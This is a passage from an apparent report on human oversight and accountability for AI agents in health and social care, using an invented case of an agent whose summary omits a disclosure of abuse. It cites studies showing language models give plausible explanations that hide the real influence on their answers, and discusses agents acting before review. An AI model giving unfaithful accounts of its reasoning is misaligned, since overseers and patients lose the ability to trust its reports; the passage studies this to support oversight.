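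A disclaimer can move the duty to check an AI system's output onto the user. If a vendor's terms state that summaries can contain errors and that the user must verify them, each of the system's errors becomes the user's failure to verify. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, also tells clinicians in its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* always to check an AI result before making a clinical decision. This is reasonable advice for a single test result, but checking a summary for omissions means reading the whole original, which removes much of the time saved. An organisation that relies on a disclaimer should be able to show that it gave its staff time to check.

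A sign-off can also take the place of scrutiny. Because the nurse's approval is in the log, the health service can report that a person reviewed the letter. But the approval is not evidence that she read the mother's message or that the letter was safe to send.

Finally, investigators may be unable to reproduce or reconstruct the output. If the vendor has kept only the finished summary, they cannot tell why it omits the abuse. The model may have dropped it, the software may have cut off the end of a long message, or an instruction may have limited the summary to feeding and appointments. Different people would have to answer for each fault.

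### Why a single site may miss a fault

Suppose a vendor claims that 1 per cent of its tool's summaries contain a serious error. A care provider checks 1,000 summaries and finds 15 errors, when the claim implies about 10. If each summary had an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the number of errors, X, would follow a binomial distribution. The probability of finding 15 or more would be:

P(X ≥ 15) = 1 − P(X ≤ 14) ≈ 0.08

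A tool that met the vendor's claim would therefore do at least this badly in about 8 per cent of such checks. The care provider has reason to keep checking the tool, but it cannot show that the claim is false.

Suppose that ten care providers each check 1,000 summaries and each find 15 errors. Each could reasonably attribute its own result to chance. Together, however, they have found 150 errors in 10,000 summaries, when the claim implies about 100. If the claim were true, the probability of finding 150 or more would be less than two in a million, so the combined results refute it.

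The observed error rate is 1.5 per cent in both calculations, but chance is a less plausible explanation for the excess errors in the larger sample. The number of errors typically varies by chance by about one standard deviation, which is √(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of summaries and p is the claimed error rate. This is about 3 errors for 1,000 summaries and 10 for 10,000. The excess of 5 errors in the smaller sample is therefore about 1.6 standard deviations, while the excess of 50 in the larger sample is about 5 standard deviations.

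A single site will often miss a real fault of this size. By a common convention, a result counts as evidence against a claim if it would happen by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. With 1,000 summaries, that requires at least 16 errors, and a tool with a true error rate of 1.5 per cent would produce that many in only about 43 per cent of checks. A patient who sees one or two summaries cannot estimate the rate at all.

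Whoever holds the pooled data can therefore detect faults that a single site or patient cannot. This will often be the vendor, if customers report errors to it, but a regulator or national health body could also collect the reports. A vendor with 10,000 results faces less uncertainty than a site with 1,000, so it cannot use the site's level of uncertainty as an excuse.

Pooling works only if the sites use the same version of the tool and count errors in the same way. The errors must also be roughly independent, because the calculation will overstate the evidence if one faulty template spoils 50 letters at once. The definition of an error can also be disputed. Gitau observes that specialists disagree about borderline cells, so 94 per cent accuracy on a test means agreement with a particular set of expert labels, not that the software is right about 94 per cent of patients.

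An average can also hide a dangerous pattern. Gitau warns that software may perform well on typical cells and fail on the variants most common in aggressive disease. Suppose a tool summarises 10,000 messages, 200 of which mention abuse. It omits the abuse from 50 summaries but makes no other serious errors. Its overall error rate is 0.5 per cent, half of what the vendor claimed, yet it has missed the abuse in a quarter of the messages that mentioned it. Care providers need separate error rates for the cases where mistakes do most harm. Because such cases are rare at any one site, pooling data across sites is more important.

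### The records needed to reconstruct an action

To question people about an agent's action, a forum first has to establish what happened. That requires several records made at the time.

| Record | What it could establish in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Inputs, including everything in the model's context | Whether the sentences about abuse reached the model |
| Model and software version, with settings such as temperature | Whether a recent update had changed the tool's behaviour |
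| Instructions from the vendor and the care provider | Whether someone had told the model to cover only certain subjects |
| Permissions | Who allowed the agent to send letters without a check that the address was safe |
| Tool calls, meaning commands to other software, with the replies and times | What the agent filed, and when and where it sent the letter |
| Output, before and after any edits | Whether the model or a person removed the disclosure |
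| The reviewer's decision and reasons | What the nurse looked at and why she approved the letter |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls such a chain of records "decision–action lineage". It runs from the source data through the system's inference, recommendation and decision to the action and its effect, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. Recording the effect is important in safeguarding because a log can end too early, as in the invented case, where the agent's log ends at dispatch, before the letter has reached the house.

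NHS Resolution advises organisations to know which AI tools and versions were in use at a particular time, and to keep a log of contracts and permitted uses. It says staff should record how they considered an AI output and any reasons for following or overriding it. Organisations should also document the measures and thresholds they use to detect drift, a change in a model's performance over time, and how they control changes to those thresholds. NHS Resolution presents these records mainly as a way to help defend claims, but they could equally help a patient bring one.

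The guidance does not mention a model's instructions, an agent's permissions or its tool calls, so it is better suited to tools that advise a clinician than to agents that act. A care provider that followed it exactly could show which version of the agent was running on the day of the mother's message, but might not be able to show who had allowed the agent to post letters.

Keeping full records also creates a risk, because the log would contain the mother's account of the abuse. The health service would have to restrict access to the log as carefully as to the original message.

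### Why rerunning the model or asking it to explain is not enough

An investigator without these records might put the mother's message through the system again. The new summary could differ from the old one by chance. Setting the temperature to zero does not always prevent this, because servers that process many requests together can introduce tiny rounding differences, which may change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model selects. The vendor may also have replaced the model, and the baby's record, which was part of the context, may have changed. A second summary that includes the abuse would not explain why the first left it out.

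Running the message repeatedly would help a forum judge what the vendor could have foreseen, provided that the investigator used the same version and context. If 300 of 1,000 summaries omitted the abuse, ordinary testing should have revealed the problem, but if only one did, the vendor would have had much more difficulty finding it.

Asking the model why it omitted the abuse would not settle the matter either. Experiments support the Law Commission's warning that such explanations are unreliable. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then became more likely to choose A when it was wrong. They gave plausible reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern.

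Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to questions and examined the cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 per cent. Newer models have since replaced both and may do better, but an investigator still has to check a model's explanation against records made at the time, because a false explanation can be as fluent as a true one.

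NHS Resolution asks organisations to ensure that clinicians can interpret an AI recommendation. A vendor can help without relying on explanations the model generates of its own output, for example by linking each sentence of a summary to the passage that supports it. A nurse can follow those links to check what the summary includes, but she has to read the original message to find what it leaves out.

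## What human oversight must include to be meaningful

A nurse needs enough time to read the original message and the ability to stop the letter if she finds a problem. Policies that promise a "human in the loop", meaning a person somewhere in an automated process, often guarantee neither.

### Four conditions, and what happens when one is missing

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen. They argue that a clinician's judgement protects patients only when the clinician understands the system, has time to assess its outputs, has the authority to challenge them and can intervene in practice. Each of the invented cases below lacks only one of these four conditions.

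To oversee an AI tool meaningfully, a reviewer must know its limits. Suppose a hospital doctor checks discharge letters that an AI tool has drafted. She has ten minutes for each letter, may reject any of them and can switch the tool off, but nobody has told her that it reads only the last 20 pages of a patient's notes. One letter omits a dangerous reaction to an anaesthetic on the patient's first day in hospital. Because the letter reads well and she doesn't know about the page limit, she has no reason to search the early notes.

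A GP knows where the same tool goes wrong and can reject its letters with one click, but has 20 minutes to approve 60 of them, or 20 seconds each. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Price's argument that this shortage of time is normal. Price thinks that rushed health systems, especially poorly funded ones, leave little room for the careful oversight that current rules assume.

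A social worker has the time and training to see that an AI-drafted assessment understates the risk to a child, and the editing function works. However, she lacks the authority to correct the tool's risk rating herself, because her council forbids staff to change it without the agreement of a panel that meets once a month.

Finally, suppose a pharmacist is authorised to cancel any order an AI agent places, knows the agent's weaknesses and has time to check its work. But the agent sends orders to an outside supplier immediately, and the supplier accepts cancellations only by phone on weekdays. If the pharmacist finds a wrong dose on a Saturday, they can't cancel the order that weekend. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call such powers "pseudo-options" because the person only seems able to influence the result.

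*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that a clinician must be able to keep working safely when the system is unavailable. If the pharmacist's ward has no other way to order medicines, switching off the agent would also endanger patients, so staff will hesitate to do it.

### The overseer's attention and motives

Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight by its purpose, which they take to be reducing risk. An overseer needs the ability to change what the system does or its effects (causal power) and enough knowledge of the situation to choose the right action (epistemic access). These two conditions cover most of what the commentary's four cover. Sterz and colleagues add two more, self-control and fitting intentions, which concern the overseer's state of mind.

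An overseer lacks self-control if they are too exhausted or bored to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles and sees almost nothing happen. In a hospital, it might be a nurse at the end of a night shift who has approved 300 correct notes in a row. An overseer lacks fitting intentions if they do not want to reduce the risk, or want something else more. For example, a clinic manager may have full power to reject the agent's letters but a strong reason to approve them, because the manager's appraisal depends on clearing a backlog.

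The first three of the four conditions are also the ones that Sterz and colleagues set for moral responsibility. A person who could not have known about an error, or could not have stopped it, is therefore not morally responsible for failing to stop it. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating this as a legal definition, and the person may still owe an explanation.

People seem to notice when they lack these conditions. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. The experiment measured feelings about a simulated task, so it does not establish how clinicians would behave.

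Holding overseers accountable can improve or weaken their oversight. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to explain their decisions may check more carefully. But if staff have to file a report when they override the system but not when they accept its output, some will accept outputs they doubt.

### Tracking and tracing

A system can be out of control even when a person approves its every action. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) begins with autonomous weapons, where an operator might only press a button whenever a light comes on. It proposes two necessary conditions for control, which apply to the whole system of people and machines.

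The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. *Meaningful human control* (2021) specifies that this person must have proper moral and technical understanding of what the system can do.

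A system can meet either condition without the other. Suppose an engineer knows that an agent posts letters to the address on file whatever the patient has written. The engineer's understanding satisfies tracing, but the agent fails tracking because it ignores a patient's warning that the address is unsafe. Another agent might satisfy tracking by handling such warnings correctly, but fail tracing because the contractor who configured it has left and nobody at the hospital or the vendor understands how it handles them or when it would fail.

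*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains tracking as a counterfactual relation, in which the system's behaviour changes when the reasons for it change. In the invented case, a tester could check for this by running the mother's message through the agent with and without the two sentences about abuse. If the summary and letter come out the same, the agent is not responding to the most important fact in the message. Because the agent's output is probabilistic, the tester would need to repeat the test many times and compare how often each version leads to a warning.

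The same paper draws on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal reasons, which are narrow and close to the action, and distal reasons, which are more general and remote. A system can track the proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to track the distal ones. The agent moved the mother's appointment as she wanted, but it failed to respond to the health service's more general reason for reading her messages, which is to keep her and her baby safe.

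It is harder to settle whose reasons the system should track. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* reports an argument that they must be the reasons people ought to act on, not just whatever motivates them. On that view, an agent that clears a backlog at patients' expense is not under meaningful control, even if it does exactly what a manager wants.

### Several layers of overseers

One person rarely has all the knowledge and power that oversight requires, so *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist might correct an AI-generated report on one patient. In the systemic layer, someone watches results across many patients and has the system retrained or redesigned if its performance drifts. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces the law and the contract.

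In every layer, the overseer has to monitor the system and intervene when necessary. Gaube and colleagues break monitoring into three steps: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and they must interpret it correctly. Separating these steps helps to locate a failure. In the mother's case, the first step failed because the summary did not contain the information. The health service had to fix that step, since training the nurse to read summaries more carefully would not have helped.

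Intervention depends on the overseer's capability, including their authority, skill and willingness, and on whether a suitable action is feasible at that moment. A radiologist can correct one report but cannot retrain the software, so real-time overseers need a way to pass problems on to the people responsible for systemic oversight.

Adding overseers does not necessarily increase oversight. Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This shows that the template can expose unclear roles, but they did not measure whether using it prevents harm.

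Under all of these accounts, meaningful oversight requires the human to have some combination of understanding and power, not merely to be present. The accounts differ mainly in what they examine.

| Account | What it examines | Conditions | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van de Sande and colleagues | Oversight of a medical AI system | Knowledge, time, authority, practical ability to intervene | Time as a separate condition |
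| Sterz and colleagues | The individual overseer | Causal power, epistemic access, self-control, fitting intentions | The overseer's attention and motives |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | The whole system of people and machines | Tracking and tracing | Whether the system responds to the right reasons |
| Gaube and colleagues | Layers of overseers | Available information that people notice and interpret; capability and a feasible intervention | Faults that one reviewer cannot see or fix |

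### The nurse's batch

Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, describe oversight as asymmetric when a person has a duty to check an AI output but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do it properly. A serious shortage of any one of these is enough. The definition applies to one person and one task at a time, so the same nurse might have ample time to check appointment dates but far too little to check summaries against their sources.

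The idea comes from a study of 64 public Reddit threads containing 2,848 comments, mostly about discharging patients from hospital. Only four of the main threads dealt with AI documentation, and the researchers could not verify what contributors said about their workplaces. The study therefore raises a useful question but provides little evidence of how common the problem is. Some contributors expected managers to fill the time AI saves with extra work while staff still had to do the checking.

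In the mother's case, the nurse had a duty to check, but the record of her click does not show whether she was able to. If the batch held 40 messages and each took two minutes to read and compare with its summary, she needed 80 minutes. If her rota allowed 15, she had about 22 seconds for each. She also needed to know that the tool sometimes omits brief disclosures, and to be able to hold back one letter without delaying the other 39. Once the letter went out, she could no longer intervene in practice.

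Suppose instead that she had two hours, had seen examples of missed disclosures in training and could easily reject a letter. A forum could then fairly ask her why she did not open the message. It would still have to ask the health service why the approval screen hid the messages behind a link and let her approve all the letters at once.

The service could show each message beside its summary and require a separate decision on each letter. It could also show the nurse the message first and ask her to record any concern before the summary appears. Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are less swayed by a system's output if they have to think about the case first, although they like such systems less. For messages that may disclose abuse, the service may have to accept the lost time if it uses an agent.

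### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 turns some of these conditions into legal duties, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A documentation tool is high-risk if it is a medical device that an independent assessor, known as a notified body, must approve. Atiku and colleagues explain that generating clinical text does not by itself make a tool high-risk. An agent that summarises messages and moves appointments might therefore fall outside Article 14, even though its errors can endanger people. The Act is not law in England, but vendors that sell in both England and the EU may build one product to meet it.

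The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the first two of the article's five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires vendors to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the vendor could reasonably foresee, such as staff approving outputs without reading them.

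Paragraph 3 requires measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The vendor builds some into the product and identifies others for the care provider to carry out. Under paragraph 4, the vendor must supply the system so that overseers can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
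| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The vendor does not disclose that the tool cuts off long messages |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output | Training praises the tool's accuracy and never shows staff a convincing error |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | The screen displays "low risk" without saying what the risk is or how certain the system is |
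| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The software files a note before the reviewer can reject it |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The stop button leaves the old appointment cancelled and no new one booked |

Paragraph 5 concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border work. This has little direct bearing on most care, but it is the only part of the article that specifies how many people must check.

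Article 26(2) separately requires care providers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions time, although "support" could include it. According to Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*, the vendor must provide suitable screens and instructions, while the hospital must ensure that its staff can exercise oversight in practice.

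*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* applies the rules to software that reads prostate scans, rules out disease in some without a radiologist, and sends uncertain ones for manual review. The paper argues that staff must also be able to override the software's decisions and send any case to a radiologist, for example when an image is blurred, and that they should record why.

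Sterz and colleagues examined a near-final version of the article and found that some requirements were much more specific than others. It describes a stop button precisely, but "understand" could mean almost anything. It singles out automation bias and omits exhaustion, lack of motivation and other biases. It also requires overseers to understand the output without mentioning the input. A nurse can interpret a summary perfectly and still miss an omission without knowing what the original message said.

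Testing for compliance is therefore difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a reject button exists, but to learn whether reviewers use the button when they should, a care provider would have to give them some outputs it knows are wrong.

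Article 14 does not yet apply to AI medical devices. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026 for a list of high-risk uses that includes emergency triage, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and the Council moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 in their agreement of 7 May 2026 on simplifying the rules. Hogan Lovells report that the agreement did not adopt a Commission proposal to take most AI medical devices out of the Act's scope. That proposal could have left such devices without an explicit oversight duty, because the EU's medical device regulation does not contain one.

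### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

UK data protection law restricts certain decisions that organisations make without meaningful human involvement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote these rules by replacing Article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026.

Under Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated if no person had meaningful involvement in taking it. The restrictions apply to significant decisions, which have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. When judging whether involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can specify in regulations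 what does or does not qualify.

The Act relaxed the rules for most personal data. Organisations can now generally use such data to make significant automated decisions, provided they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Health data has stricter protection because it belongs to the law's "special categories". Article 22B prohibits a solely automated significant decision that relies even partly on such data, with two exceptions. The first is that the person has given explicit consent to the processing. The second is that the processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract with the person or required or authorised by law. Health services usually process records under a different provision, for delivering health and social care, which is not enough by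 itself to permit a solely automated decision.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanwashing* that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection authority, has long maintained that human input "needs to be meaningful". Under its guidance on AI and data protection, reviewers must do more than routinely apply the system's recommendation. They must weigh up the recommendation, consider all the available input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The office wrote this guidance under the old Article 22 and placed it under review after the Act passed, so care providers should check for a newer version before relying on its wording.

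By that standard, the nurse's approval of the batch was not meaningful, because she did not look at the input. But the rules might not apply here, because filing a summary and confirming an appointment may not count as a significant decision, even though the consequences for the mother could be severe. The rules would much more clearly apply to an agent that decided whether to refer her baby to children's services. The law's separate duties to keep personal data accurate and secure apply in either case.

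The rules also give organisations a reason to exaggerate human involvement. If a person was meaningfully involved, the decision is not solely automated, and the special rights to human intervention and to contest the result do not apply. The word "meaningful" should stop an organisation from using a token reviewer to avoid these duties, but only if somebody checks. Yu (2026) argues in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* that patients should be able to reach a person who can review, alter or reverse an AI-assisted decision. That would help a patient who disputes a decision, but not one who, like the mother, does not yet know about it.

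### Oversight before and after the approval screen

Before an output reaches a practitioner, other people have decided what the screen shows, how much evidence the care provider required before buying the tool, and how many outputs each reviewer has to check. *Proposed Policy Positions*, from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), divides oversight into four "loops" to cover these decisions. It concerns clinical decision support tools, but its categories also fit agents.

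In the design loop, clinicians and patients help create and refine the tool. In the mother's case, people who have experienced domestic abuse might have warned the vendor that a letter to a shared home can be dangerous, a risk that an engineer testing appointment changes could easily overlook.

The clinical loop covers use at the point of care, including who receives the output, how the software presents it and whether the clinician accepts it. The nurse worked in this loop, and most discussion of a "human in the loop" is limited to it.

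The governance loop covers what an organisation deploys and where, who approves it, and on what evidence. Here the health service could have limited the agent to messages about appointments, or refused to buy it unless the vendor changed the approval screen. A hospital has the most influence over a vendor before signing the contract. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that institutions must also specify who reviews AI-assisted decisions, when, with what information and authority, and how they record the review.

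In the learning loop, people monitor the tool after deployment, look for drift and manage updates. If nurses at several sites each correct a summary that omits a disclosure but don't report it, the fault in the tool remains even though those summaries have been fixed.

AMIA argues that having a clinician check the output is not enough, because clinicians have limited information in any one encounter and are trained in medicine, not computing. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* similarly argues that specialists who examine the digestive system with a camera can interpret an output in light of the patient in front of them, but cannot inspect the training data or detect a gradual decline in performance by themselves.

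Oversight should also increase with risk. AMIA wants the strictest regulatory scrutiny for systems that act directly on patient data without a clinician in between. It also wants people to review a system's explanations and documentation, instead of leaving this entirely to a second AI system. When agents act before anyone reviews the action, more of the oversight has to come from the design, governance and learning loops, since the clinical loop may begin only after the action has taken effect.

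### The charge of humanwashing

Some critics think that the phrase "human in the loop" does more harm than good. Wilson and colleagues call its indiscriminate use "humanwashing", after greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They trace the idea of the loop to remotely controlled robots, whose sensors send information to an operator, who sends instructions back. In everyday speech, however, keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means keeping them informed, usually without expecting them to act. An organisation can therefore say that it has a human in the loop when that person is only kept informed, and let the public assume that the person controls the system.

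Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green's argument that policies requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed algorithms in government and let agencies avoid accountability for the harm those algorithms cause. A nominal reviewer makes the system look safe when the agency adopts it and gives the agency someone to blame when it fails. A 2026 Viewpoint in *The Lancet*, summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?*, also describes nominal oversight in healthcare as more symbolic reassurance than protection, partly because a single, supposedly neutral reviewer may miss harms to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once.

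False reassurance matters because patients value human review. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3 per cent of patients considered the specialist's oversight necessary when AI assists an examination. A patient who hears that a doctor checks every result may reasonably stop asking how the system works.

Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that research on human oversight has produced mixed results, but argue against abandoning it before anyone has defined what would make it effective. They cite studies in which operators caught a system's errors, and others in which a better division of work improved decisions. In one design, the software produces a set of possible answers with a known minimum probability of containing the right one. The software proceeds alone if the set contains one answer, and a person chooses if it contains several. For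 certain tasks, people made more accurate decisions when the software narrowed their options this way. The method suits classification, such as naming the type of cell in an image, better than free-text summaries, which have no short list of possible answers.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Wilson and colleagues want anyone who advertises human review to say what effect the reviewer has and to produce evidence of it, but they do not claim that review is always worthless. A care provider could begin by comparing its reviewers' decisions with an independent check. Suppose that careful rereading of a random sample suggests that 2 per cent of an agent's draft letters are unsafe to send, or about 200 in 10,000. If reviewers approved all 10,000 without a change, they stopped none of the unsafe letters.

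## How well people catch AI errors

A care provider can test its reviewers by giving them outputs it knows are wrong. Researchers have done this with doctors, pathologists and programmers, with widely varying results. Primary care doctors missed most of the errors in one set of draft messages, while pathologists in another trial adopted only about one in ten wrong predictions.

### Draft messages and diagnostic advice

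In the experiment closest to the mother's case, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in a hospital system around Baltimore and Washington. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four drafts contained a factual inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), the doctors submitted 35 to 45 per cent of the erroneous drafts without any edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately. So only about a quarter to a third of the doctors caught a given error, yet 75 per cent of all the doctors considered the drafts safe.

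Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half the doctors unaltered recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

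Doctors with access to unaltered AI advice scored 84.9 per cent on average for their diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3 per cent for those with access to flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If all of it came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted the model, so some doctors never saw the errors.

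The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in another simulation, incorrect AI recommendations made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

Advice that is usually right can still help overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 of their right ones. In 48 cases, a doctor started with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of them.

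In all of these experiments, the AI only gave advice or drafted text for a doctor to use. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 36 people supervising an AI agent that wrote computer code. Some of the code was correct, some failed a visible check, and some passed every check but contained a defect. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Many checked the code, but with generic tests that could not have revealed the defects. The fact that a reviewer ran checks or felt confident is therefore poor evidence that the review worked.

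### Errors and edits in AI-written notes

Researchers know much more about the errors in AI-drafted consultation notes than about how many of those errors clinicians catch. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 doctors used a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. The doctors assessed 356 of their own drafts and found accidental omissions in 18 per cent, invented content in 11.5 per cent and, in 5.3 per cent, errors that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

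The vendor also supplied editing data for 960 notes. Doctors left 14.9 per cent of them unedited and changed a median of 9 per cent of the words, with individual doctors' averages ranging from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent. These figures cannot show how many errors doctors missed, because an unedited note may have needed no changes (68 per cent of the assessed drafts had no faults) and a heavily edited note may still contain a serious error.

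In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial tools and found at least one verified error in 31.3 per cent of the 565 resulting notes. Two of the tools recorded physical examinations during telephone consultations, where no examination was possible. AI models checked the notes, and two clinicians who reviewed samples without knowing the verdicts upheld 32 of 33 findings.

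The error rate depended heavily on how strictly the checkers counted errors. When Fox and colleagues replaced a strict instruction with a lenient one, the same model confirmed 79 per cent of suspected errors, up from 9.3 per cent. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 per cent of the sampled notes contained an error. A care provider comparing two vendors' error rates therefore needs to know how each vendor counted errors.

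Neither study measured which errors clinicians miss when signing a note. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, argue that published research on these tools has mostly measured time saved and burnout. They found no study of whether trainee doctors catch the errors in the notes they sign.

Older evidence suggests that human review can work well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. But those errors may be easier to catch than a language model's, because misheard words often leave visible nonsense on the page, while a language model's mistakes usually read as well as the rest of the note.

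### Earlier experiments and what has changed

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. People without it did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that it failed to report, and some followed its advice even when it contradicted other instruments they knew to be accurate. *Black Box Warning* quotes the researchers' conclusion that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information.

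The same review describes a study of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary drug treatment.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the very experienced, so expertise gave only partial protection. The researchers made up the suggestions themselves, and wrong ones were far more common than a hospital would tolerate.

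Later studies have found smaller effects in some settings. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, then saw AI advice and could revise their estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. This figure is not comparable with Dratsch's, because the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) gives a more useful denominator, because it reports how often the AI was wrong, which was 120 times in 5,264 observations. Twelve observations met the study's definition of harm from adopting the AI's error.

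People defer to some kinds of advice more than others, and they also defer on tasks that depend on judgement. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5 per cent of cases correctly when the software's suggestion was right and 40 per cent when it was wrong.

### Why reviewers miss errors

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts accepted wrong AI advice about as often under time pressure as without it, but when they accepted it under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. The experts could see the whole image in both conditions, so the result may not apply to a reviewer who has no time to open the source message. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* cites figures showing that US primary care doctors handle about 150 inbox messages in 1.5 hours a day, or 36 seconds per message.

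Reviewers also learn from experience that the system is usually right. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed checked an AI tool's work carefully at first, then stopped after deciding that it was doing a good job. This is often a sensible way to save time. A nurse who has approved 300 correct summaries has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, but those summaries are little evidence that the tool will handle an unusual message correctly, which is where it is most likely to fail.

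People are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, even when no AI is involved. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested people who sorted images by whether they contained a target. People missed a larger share of targets as targets became rarer, and in one experiment individuals missed more than half of them when 10 per cent of images contained one. Combining several people's judgements did not solve this, because rarity had biased them all in the same direction. A second reviewer may therefore add less protection than a manager expects. Reviewers may also miss a larger share of an AI system's errors as the system becomes more accurate and makes fewer of them.

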